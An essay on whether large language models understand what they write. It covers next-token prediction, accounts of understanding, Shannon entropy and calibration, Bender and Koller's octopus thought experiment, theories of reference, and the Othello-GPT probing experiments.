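# Do Language Models Understand What They Write, and How Much Certainty Can They Give?

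## How language models produce text, and what understanding and uncertainty mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and can use them to write. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them about law, medicine, history and mathematics, and get fluent prose back whether or not the content is true. Public debate tends to confuse the question of whether such a system understands what it writes about with the question of how far anyone can rely on its output.

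According to one popular argument, language models cannot give anyone certainty because they do not understand the world they write about and so have no means of telling true from false. Developers train them to produce plausible text, meaning text likely to follow whatever came before it, and plausible text can be false.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe text generation as a random walk through a web of words, in which true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution. On their account, an answer is correct when the probabilities happen to match the facts or an outside mechanism makes them match. A search engine returned documents for the user to judge, but a language model returns one finished answer, and they worry that this gives the user "the feeling of knowing without the labor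 of judgment". They call this condition Epistemia and hold that it persists even when the answers are accurate.

Each step of the argument has a weakness. Calling the models machines for plausible text describes only the first stage of their training. It also describes what they were trained to do, not how the resulting network works. Plausible text can be false, but that doesn't establish how often it is, and the rate varies enormously by subject. The most likely continuation of "Water freezes at" is nearly always right, while no pattern in the language will reveal an obscure person's birthday. Whether the models understand depends on what "understand" means. The conclusion about certainty does not follow even if all the earlier steps are true.

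A language model's lack of understanding would not by itself mean that people cannot get knowledge from it, because they often get knowledge from things that understand nothing. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, a reply to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, give the telescope, the database and the statistical procedure as examples. People can get knowledge from these tools because they have settled what may go in, how to check what comes out, and who is responsible for their use. Cabitza and Colombo also think Quattrociocchi and colleagues' comparison is unfair because it sets a person with colleagues, archives and institutions against a model without any surrounding support, although people on their own are often badly calibrated too and much of their reliability comes from replication, review and written records.

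This reply shows that a lack of understanding does not settle the matter, but it supports only uses that have such checks. An astronomer knows the telescope's error, while someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually has nothing comparable. Even critics of the models sometimes accept the underlying point. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the models as reliable transmitters of information that people have already reasoned out, but says they cannot justify what they transmit and will reproduce bad data as readily as good.

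### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common method that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number (359, 71 and 66291). The network turns each of these numbers into a list of numbers, then uses many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

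Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and each city name is one token. A model might assign a probability of 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.12 to "Sydney" and 0.03 to "Melbourne", and spread the remaining 0.05 over all other tokens (these figures are invented). The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence. If it always picks the most likely token, it will write "Canberra". If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will write "Sydney" about one time in eight, and that sentence will be as grammatical as the correct one.

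Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that nothing in this list of numbers labels "Canberra" as true. But the 0.80 arises because people who write about Australia mostly know its capital, and the training text reflects that knowledge.

Training changes the model's probabilities to reduce a score called the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after "I really like", and the overall loss is the average across all tokens. In the Australian example, the loss on the next token is 0.22 if the training text continues with "Canberra" and 2.12 if it continues with "Sydney". An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its arithmetic, to lower the average. Because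 the loss measures only how well the model predicts the training text, a web page that gets the capital wrong moves the weights towards that error.

Choosing each word based on the text before it is an old idea. The mathematician Claude Shannon generated English this way by hand in the 1940s. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he describes opening a book at random, choosing a word, finding the same word on another page, writing down the word that follows it, and then repeating the search with the new word. One sample contains the nearly sensible run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", although each word in it depends only on the word before.

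A present-day model computes its probabilities from all the preceding text, using a mechanism called attention that lets every token's representation draw on the others. If "baseball" appeared earlier, the representation of "bat" can lose its animal features. For this reason, Cabitza and Colombo object that the random walk is too crude a picture. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do let the probabilities depend on the full context, so their description is formally correct, but it leaves out how the model computes those probabilities, which is the interesting part.

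In the talk *Intuitions on language models*, Wei (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, describes next-word prediction on a large corpus as learning a huge number of tasks at once. Wei gives the prompt "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to", where "drink" and "study" are both good guesses and "aardvark" is a poor one. Filling that blank takes some information about students, while other blanks require grammar, geography or arithmetic.

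### From predictor to assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls the result a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine. It can continue text well, but it follows instructions badly.

Post-training turns the network into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, so that it learns the question-and-answer format. Human raters then compare outputs, and another round of training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many recent models also train on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and learn to produce a long string of intermediate "reasoning" tokens before the reply. This training rewards correct results, whether or not the text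 that led to them was likely. So "trained to produce plausible text" no longer describes the whole process.

Descriptions of how much each stage contributes depend partly on the writer's choice of metaphor. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, likewise describes the other methods as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Prediction is still improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on OpenAI's own code, and calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open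 weight models improve 52%*, found that among models with downloadable weights, scores on a general index of capabilities rose even when the quality of next-token prediction was held constant, about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models. At least in that group, then, a good part of the progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the closed models of the leading companies.

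A system's training target doesn't establish the limits of what the system can do, because a simple target can require complicated means. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that language models cannot reason because developers pretrain them to reduce prediction error, and so they only predict tokens. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

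The comparison blocks an inference, but it doesn't show that language models understand what they write. A network could also lower its loss by memorising. The extreme case is Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each exchange in a gigantic database of all possible ones. Language models are not Blockheads, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only so much. A more careful sceptic can still say that they do well on questions similar to the training examples and fail on others. In support of this view, Millière and Buckner also report that a superficial change in the wording of a task can make performance collapse. Nobody can settle this from the training target, so one has to examine the trained system, which requires knowing what to look for.

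### What "understanding" could mean

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science, provides the most useful framework. It starts from the point that the question "Do language models understand?" is incomplete until someone specifies which system and which subject they mean. A trained model on its own is one system, the same model with web access is another, and a model together with the person prompting it is a third. A system may also understand one subject but not another.

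The framework then offers two basic accounts of what understanding consists in. On a model-based account, understanding a subject consists in having internal representations or algorithms that match it. A world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and helps to produce the output, would qualify. But a system can have a matching representation without using it. Few people would say that someone who constantly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if a scan showed the law somehow encoded in that person's brain.

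On an ability-based account, understanding is the ability to do things well, such as answer questions, make predictions and solve problems. This view goes back to Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, and it fits the practice of testing AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. However, it is hard to infer a general ability from a finite test. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Such a score is good evidence that a person understands the law because examiners know how people come to pass, but that knowledge may not apply to a machine.

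Chen and colleagues add two optional requirements to either account. The first is a suitable causal history. They describe an image classifier that sorts a picture into "class 949". On the historical view, this counts as classifying strawberries because the people who labelled the training pictures were looking at strawberries. Some philosophers argue that language models are connected to the world in a similar way, through the people who wrote their training text; others deny that text alone can supply the connection. The second optional requirement is conscious experience. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a girl of 13 is talking about love, and her mother replies that she doesn't know what it is. The mother means that her daughter has not experienced love, not that she misunderstands the word. There is no accepted way to measure such experience, so this requirement is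 hard to apply to any machine.

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from mixing up what understanding is with what counts as evidence for it. On an ability-based account, good performance across a wide enough range of tasks is understanding, while on a model-based account the same performance is possibly misleading evidence of what is going on inside the system.

### Two predictors of falling objects

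Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems. Both take a number of seconds as input and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a table of previously observed distances after one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION contains a formula from Newtonian physics, d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For two seconds it gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres.

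On one test, the table LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and the formula EQUATION for only 76%. EQUATION leaves out air friction, which slowed the real objects, while the entries in LOOK-UP already reflect it. Two scientists agree on these facts but judge the systems differently. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is all or part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode treats performance as indirect evidence, looks inside the two systems, and prefers EQUATION because it captures something about what determines the distances.

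A model-based account supports Dr Decode, because EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not. The verdict of an ability-based account depends on the test. It seems to support Dr Benchmark at first, but it can support the opposite verdict if the test includes times missing from the table. For 3.7 seconds, for example, EQUATION returns about 67 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. An account based on causal history gives a less clear verdict. If the entries in the table are real measurements, LOOK-UP has a direct link to actual falling objects, though only to a narrow set of them, and the story does not specify where EQUATION came from. Conscious experience does not help distinguish the two systems.

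Most ways of judging understanding therefore favor EQUATION, even though it has the lower score. LOOK-UP is still the better choice for finding a distance at one of the times in its table, so a system that understands less can be more reliable within its range. Its 83% record on one test is a reason to trust it on similar inputs, but not elsewhere. EQUATION's formula gives some reason to expect decent answers even at times nobody has tried. Understanding thus matters even to someone who only wants correct answers, and the best reason is that it affects how far a good record applies beyond the questions tested. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the record alone may be enough.

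### Actual and felt uncertainty

The word "certainty" also has two senses. A person's actual uncertainty about a question is how often they would be wrong given the information they have, while their felt uncertainty is how unsure they feel. The two often differ. Chen and colleagues note the same of understanding, where the sense of having understood something is a poor guide to whether one has. Critics of language models usually claim that a fluent answer makes people feel less uncertain without reducing their actual uncertainty.

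Shannon's theory supplies a unit for the actual kind. A yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit of uncertainty (the statistician J. W. Tukey suggested the word, short for "binary digit"). If one answer has probability p and the other q = 1 − p, the uncertainty is

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q).

The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is already certain. Nautilus' *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* illustrates the second case with a two-headed coin. Someone who knows that both sides are heads learns nothing from being told the result of a toss.

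Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and the reader knows that a source is right 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives. By the entropy formula, the source's answer reduces the reader's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bit, a little over half. A source that is right half the time leaves the full 1 bit, however sure it sounds. Shannon remarks that flipping a coin would work just as well as using such a channel.

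An accuracy of 90% removes only about half of the uncertainty because the receiver doesn't know which answers are wrong. In the part of *Mathematical Theory of Communication* that deals with noise, Shannon illustrates this with a telegraph line that sends 1,000 even-odds symbols a second and garbles 1% of them. The line conveys 919 bits a second rather than 990, because every symbol, including the correct ones, is left with 0.081 bit of doubt. If the source that is right 90% of the time replaced all its wrong answers, and only those, with "I don't know", the average remaining uncertainty would be 0.1 bit instead of 0.47.

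This arithmetic doesn't involve understanding. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and the formula works the same way for a professor, a thermometer and a language model. To use it, the reader needs to know how often the source is right, and readers often don't know this about a language model.

Trusting a source too much can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 99% to every answer a source gives. We can score the reader as pretraining scores a model, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm (here to base 2) of the probability they gave to whatever turned out to be true. A reader who ignores the source and stays at even odds incurs a penalty of 1 bit per question. If the source is right half the time, the trusting reader's penalty averages about 3.3 bits. By this measure, the trusting reader does worse than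 the one who ignores the source whenever the source's accuracy is below roughly 85%.

The trusting reader lacks calibration, the match between confidence and how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the other percentages hold up in the same way. If it rains on only half of those days, the 70% forecasts were overconfident. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but leaves one full bit of uncertainty about whether it will rain that day. A perfectly calibrated colleague who says 90% on half of the mornings and 10% on the rest leaves only 0.47 bit.

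Researchers can measure a language model's calibration using either the network's probabilities or the confidence its answers express in words, and the two may not agree. In the Australian example, the network gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.12. Whichever word the software draws, the reader sees an unqualified statement about the capital of Australia, without the probability.

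## The octopus thought experiment: whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The best-known argument that language models do not understand what they write is a thought experiment about an octopus. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), use it to defend the claim that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. They were objecting to fellow computational linguists who wrote that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understood" or "comprehended" language. Those models were weak by present standards, but the argument concerns the kind of data a model gets, not the amount, so if it works it also covers the pretraining of much larger models.

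### The story and the argument

Two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but is excellent at finding statistical patterns. After listening for long enough, O can predict how B will answer A, and has noticed that some words appear in similar contexts. But O has never encountered the things the words refer to, so if it were shown a coconut and a mango, it could not tell which was which.

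Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk, because sociable messages only need to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to respond to similar-looking messages with praise, so O writes "Cool idea, great job!" and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. O can't give a useful answer, and A would discover the deception if she survived. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same emergency message, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

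The thought experiment rests on a distinction between form and meaning. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. Bender and Koller take that something to be communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about. Formally, meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression e with an intent i that people can use it to evoke. Understanding is the process of getting from e to i, and it often requires more than dictionary definitions. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera, the listener has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat.

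With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only forms.
3. No system can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The premise is true of some relations, since a list of first names contains nothing about the phone numbers that go with them. But it is false when one side of the relation carries information about the other. A tracker, for example, can learn a good deal from footprints about an animal he has never seen. Whether the premise holds for language therefore depends on how much information about the world the patterns of text contain.

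Bender and Koller use a second thought experiment to show what text alone leaves out. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without any record of what the programs do when they run, and then asking the model to run one. They admit the test is ridiculous and say that this is the point. Colleagues replied that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify which output a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers equipped it to recognise them, but they count this as partial grounding.

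The concession applies to more than programs. A program's output is itself a string of symbols, so a text can contain both the program and its output. The same is true of arithmetic, chess notation and formal proofs, but not of physical objects such as coconuts, which a text can only describe.

### A philosophical claim and a prediction

The octopus thought experiment builds on two well-known earlier arguments. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following rule books. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but nobody and nothing inside it does. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese, because each definition leads only to more unknown symbols.

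Searle assumes that the Chinese room answers perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller predict that any system trained only on form, including the octopus, will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also reads them as holding that complicated queries would necessarily expose the octopus. Bender and Koller therefore make two separate claims, one about what meaning is and one about what text-trained systems will be unable to do. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the claim about meaning convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all, and objects to later papers that cite Bender and Koller as if they had reported a flaw in particular models.

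The prediction has fared badly, since today's assistants give sensible advice to someone facing a bear with only a few sticks. This doesn't cleanly refute it, because developers now train assistants on much more than raw text. But O's failure was never good evidence about large models, because O had overheard only two people's conversations. The internet contains a great deal about bears, sticks, rope and injuries, and a reader of all that could work out how to lash sticks into a heavier club without being able to recognise a bear.

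Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that O could succeed with more text. They answered that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and responses. That follows only if O can do nothing but memorise. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the limits of memory, arguing that models can store only a small fraction of their training text and so have to find some other way to guess the next word.

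*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication. This is a fair objection to the story, but it does little to support the claim that language models can learn meaning from text. If the octopus can draw on a social life and still cannot learn what words mean, a network that starts from random numbers has even less to draw on.

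### Stochastic parrots

Bender and Koller think A's part in the deception matters as much as the octopus's. She assumes that whoever sends English sentences means something by them, so she finds a meaning in "Cool idea, great job!" that O didn't intend. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, extends this point into a warning about large language models. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to probabilities, with no reference to meaning. "Stochastic" refers to the role of chance. Readers find the result coherent because they are used to text written by someone with something to say. The practical danger is that a model can reproduce the insults, stereotypes and misinformation in its training text, and readers will take the output for a person's considered statement.

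The warning has held up better than the comparison to parrots. Unlike parrots, which repeat, models write sentences that nobody has written before. Even Durt, who agrees that the models understand nothing, thinks the comparison oversimplifies what they do (*The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*). But the warning depends only on readers seeing more in a fluent text than is there, and people did this long before large language models. In the 1960s, some people formed attachments to ELIZA, a simple chat program.

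### Borrowed reference

Some replies deny that a model's training data are merely form. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, narrow the question to reference, the link between a word and the thing it is about. They imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a friend, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

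Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, so his knowledge does not explain the difference. Suppose his only substantive belief about Peano comes from one sentence he read, which is false of Peano but true of Gödel. When Luke uses the name, it still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view, known as externalism, which holds that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words refer to. In one of Putnam's examples, a person who cannot tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. The statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when that person says it.

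If so little is enough for Luke to refer to Peano, it may be enough for a language model that learns from the same sentence. The sentence is more than a string of letters, because it has a history that connects it to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model counts as part of the community of speakers. They find the usual reasons for excluding models unconvincing, but they do not claim to have proved that models' words refer.

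The main dispute is over intentions. Kripke held that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor, because borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention must be minimal, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference, and they leave open whether a model can have it.

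In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that meaning requires specific intentions, which models lack. They give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Maya may have had the glasses on, or Sita may have needed them to see that far. Only the speaker's intention can settle which is meant. When a model produces these sentences, they say, there is no such intention, so there is no fact about who was wearing the glasses. They extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else under different conventions.

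Hattiangadi and Schoubye's evidence that models lack intentions is less persuasive. They point out that "bat" gets the same numerical code whether the text is about animals or cricket, but this is true only at the input, before attention adjusts the representation to fit the surrounding words. The adjusted representation then affects what the model writes next. They describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, and a model seems to have something of that general kind. They could still deny that the representation is about bats, but they would need another argument.

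Other externalists don't require the intention. Millière and Buckner report that Koch thinks a model's design serves the same purpose by keeping new uses of a word in line with old ones, and that Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough. Both views face a difficulty when a model coins a name, for instance for part of a picture it has just drawn in text characters. No earlier speaker used the name for that thing, so the model cannot have inherited the reference.

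Even if the inheritance account is right, it answers a different question from the octopus thought experiment. Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn the connection between words and things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words have that connection. Luke's case shows how different the two can be. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), which takes seriously the idea that human reference is only one kind of reference, also finds the inheritance account incomplete, although the account explains how a model's words may connect to earlier human uses.

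### Meaning as a role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that reference determines meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. Even for words that name ordinary objects, reference does not seem to be the main source of meaning. People would still recognise postage stamps if a country made them out of clear glass or intelligent ants used pheromones instead, because a stamp is, roughly, something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, the meaning of the word is its conceptual role, its place in a network with "payment", "letter" and "delivery".

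Text contains plenty of evidence about these roles because people who have the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they do not claim that models have all of human meaning. On their account, the octopus has some parts of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what a coconut looks like.

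A made-up example shows what relations alone can and cannot reveal. Suppose someone receives a table of all the distances between fifty towns, under invented names, and no map. They can draw the towns in the right arrangement, though the drawing may be rotated or mirrored. They cannot locate any of the towns from the table alone, but if they learn where three of them are, and those three do not lie in a line, they can place the other forty-seven.

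Text seems to be a little like this. Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which models trained on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, and a few examples tying words to real colours were enough to line up the rest. Søgaard thinks matching structures can supply a weak form of reference by themselves. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word representations of two languages without translated examples, and Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or only the relations between pieces of text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) extends the idea to images, sounds and brain signals, and concludes that the statistics of text can encode implicit grounding.

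Bender and Koller had named a related result that would seem to contradict them: a system that learned to translate as accurately as ordinary systems from texts in two languages that nobody had paired up. They also left themselves room to conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. They have a point, since matching English with German still connects words with words.

Another problem with the theory is that Ned Block's version required a concept to mediate between perception and action, and Millière and Buckner note that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. Also, if every meaning depends on the whole network, changing one part may change them all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a pattern of relations never determines what it is about. The table for the word "and", in which the combination is true only when both parts are, also describes an electrical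 circuit that is on only when both of its inputs are on. This objection is strong against a table with four rows but weaker against a vocabulary of many thousands of words, because far fewer things in the world could match the entire pattern. But even a single match in the world is not the same as a connection to it, and the map of the fifty towns still needs its three fixed points.

### Grounding after pretraining

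Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for the missing connection in post-training. They distinguish five ideas often called grounding, including links to the senses and links between words, and argue that the relevant one is referential. As Millière and Buckner explain the theory, an internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Functions come from a history of selection, as evolution gave the heart the function of pumping blood. Pretraining favours states that help predict text. When human raters prefer factually accurate answers, post-training favours states that help the model describe the world accurately. On this theory, a camera or robot body would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to represent the world.

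Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, objects that this later training mainly controls the output and does not significantly alter the internal representations, and points out that early GPT models showed similar abilities without it. Søgaard raises another problem by imagining a pretrained model so good that post-training leaves it unchanged. The copies from before and after would be identical, yet on this theory only the later one would refer to anything. Externalists can accept this, since they already hold that the ants' sentence and Luke's can look identical but differ in meaning because of their histories.

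A more practical worry is that raters can reward only what they can judge. A rater who doesn't know the answer will favour whatever looks accurate, and the model's states then acquire a different function. Tasks with checkable answers suit the theory better. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, training supplies the inputs and outputs missing from the Java example.

Bender and Koller's argument covers only language models, which they define as systems trained on nothing but string prediction. They accept that a system could learn meaning from data with grounding in it, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Present-day assistants fall outside the argument because they have gone through post-training, and many have also learned from images. At most, the octopus thought experiment shows that pretraining on text could not by itself have given them meaning.

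### What a training objective can settle

Some sceptics reply that the models are still only predicting text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that developers train models to predict tokens "from start to finish", so any beliefs the models have would be about which tokens go together. This argument is very close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, since it leaves out post-training and treats a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does. A network trained only to predict text may learn to translate in the process.

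The critics can correctly reply that facts about training limit what a system can learn. Millière and Buckner agree that such facts can matter, and mention mathematical proofs that networks of the present type cannot solve certain problems unless developers change their design or the way they run. No training method can recover information that has left no trace in the data. Bender and Koller reason in this way from what is missing in the data, so their argument avoids the simple version of the fallacy. But they underestimated how much information about the world text contains. Finding out how much of it a model extracts requires experiments on trained networks, such as those that look for a representation of the game board inside a model that has seen only lists of moves.

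### The sceptics in 2025 and 2026

Bender still holds the sceptical view. In the 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text. But the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Søgaard suspects that most people who say the models have no semantics would, if pressed, accept that the models capture how pieces of text relate to each other, and deny only that they connect text to the world.

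Durt offers a version of scepticism that takes the models' abilities seriously. It depends on a distinction between co-text and context. A language model has only co-text, which is the text surrounding a word. Context includes co-text and also the situation, the people involved, their purposes and everything else that helps a person make sense of what someone says.

Durt uses an example from the computer scientist Christopher Manning to show why the distinction matters. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai can learn something about the word by being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that meaning consists in a network of connections between words, and that language models therefore learn meanings. Durt replies that the description helps only because the listener already knows what India, music and wind instruments are. Someone who knew all the links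 between "shehnai" and other words, but didn't understand any of those words, would be like a person using Harnad's dictionary, where every unknown word is defined by other unknown words.

Durt therefore asks how far processing co-text (the surrounding text) can make up for missing context, and rejects the question of whether a model understands context. Processing co-text makes up for missing context remarkably well, because the patterns in text come from people using language in real situations and so carry much of the structure of those situations, and because readers supply more context when they interpret the output.

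That seems right, and it explains why a system could lack understanding and still be useful. Durt's further claim that cameras and motors would only give a model more co-text is harder to accept. A brain also receives only signals, so if turning the world into signals rules out contact with it, people have no contact with it either.

### Meaningful, true and useful

Even if the models' words have meaning, as their defenders claim, those words can still be false. Luke's message about Peano is false, but it still has meaning, since a meaningless message could not be false. Externalists deliberately require little for reference. Mandelkern and Linzen remark that a model might be totally incompetent about a subject and still refer to the things in it. Knowing that a chatbot's words refer is therefore almost no help in deciding whether to believe them.

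If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right instead, the output means nothing, but they think it can still be useful. People give it an "ersatz" meaning by reading it as if a competent speaker had produced it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly may be told that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the sentence would otherwise be silly, and learns something true. If ants traced the same words, the words would be just as true, but the reader would have no reason to believe them. The chatbot's reply deserves more trust because the process that produced it draws on what people who knew about bats have written. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the model asserts nothing, so the reader cannot be taking anyone's word for it, and they leave open how what the reader learns amounts to knowledge.

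Someone in A's position needs good advice. An octopus with access to a library might send good advice about the bear without understanding it, while B, who understands every word, might panic or not know what to do. Søgaard's two identical models would give the same answers to every question, so it can make no difference to a user which of them refers.

The theories differ in how much they bear on reliability. A system can inherit reference without knowing anything. Conceptual roles require more knowledge, and a system that correctly relates "rope", "stick" and "weight" can work out answers it has never read, much as the formula for falling objects gives distances missing from the table. Selection for accuracy would matter most, if the people or programs checking the answers can tell accurate ones from plausible ones.

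Missing context matters most when an answer depends on facts that nobody has written down. The training text contains general advice about bears, but not the length of A's sticks or the position of the bear. A model that cannot see the island has to get these details from A's message, and if she leaves one out, its reply has to be a question or a guess.

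## Othello and New York taxi routes: whether prediction builds a model of the world

Games let researchers test how much a predictor can extract from form alone, because the world behind the text is small and its exact state is known at every step. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists the squares played, such as C5, but not the colours or the flips, so a reader has to work out the position by applying the rules from the first move.

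### Reading and editing the board in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when the game starts. They didn't give the network the rules or any information about the board. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data, the error rate on sequences absent from that data was still only 0.02%.

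To test whether the network kept track of the position, the researchers used probes, small classifiers that predict whether a particular square is empty, black or white from the network's internal activity after a given move. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only computes weighted sums of that activity. It misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than its error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A probe that was itself a small two-layer network misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. Its error rate on an untrained network was still about 26%, so the probe had not simply learned to work out the board by itself.

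The network might not use the board to choose moves, even though a probe can read it from the network's activity. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board. In one example they changed the disc on E6 from white to black. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black, then let the network compute its next layer. Part of the change was lost because later layers also draw on unedited activity, so they repeated the adjustment at every remaining layer.

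If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers compared these with the network's eight most probable moves and counted the mistakes. Over 1,000 cases, the edited predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions scored against the same altered boards. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised the right moves for those positions, since they never occur.

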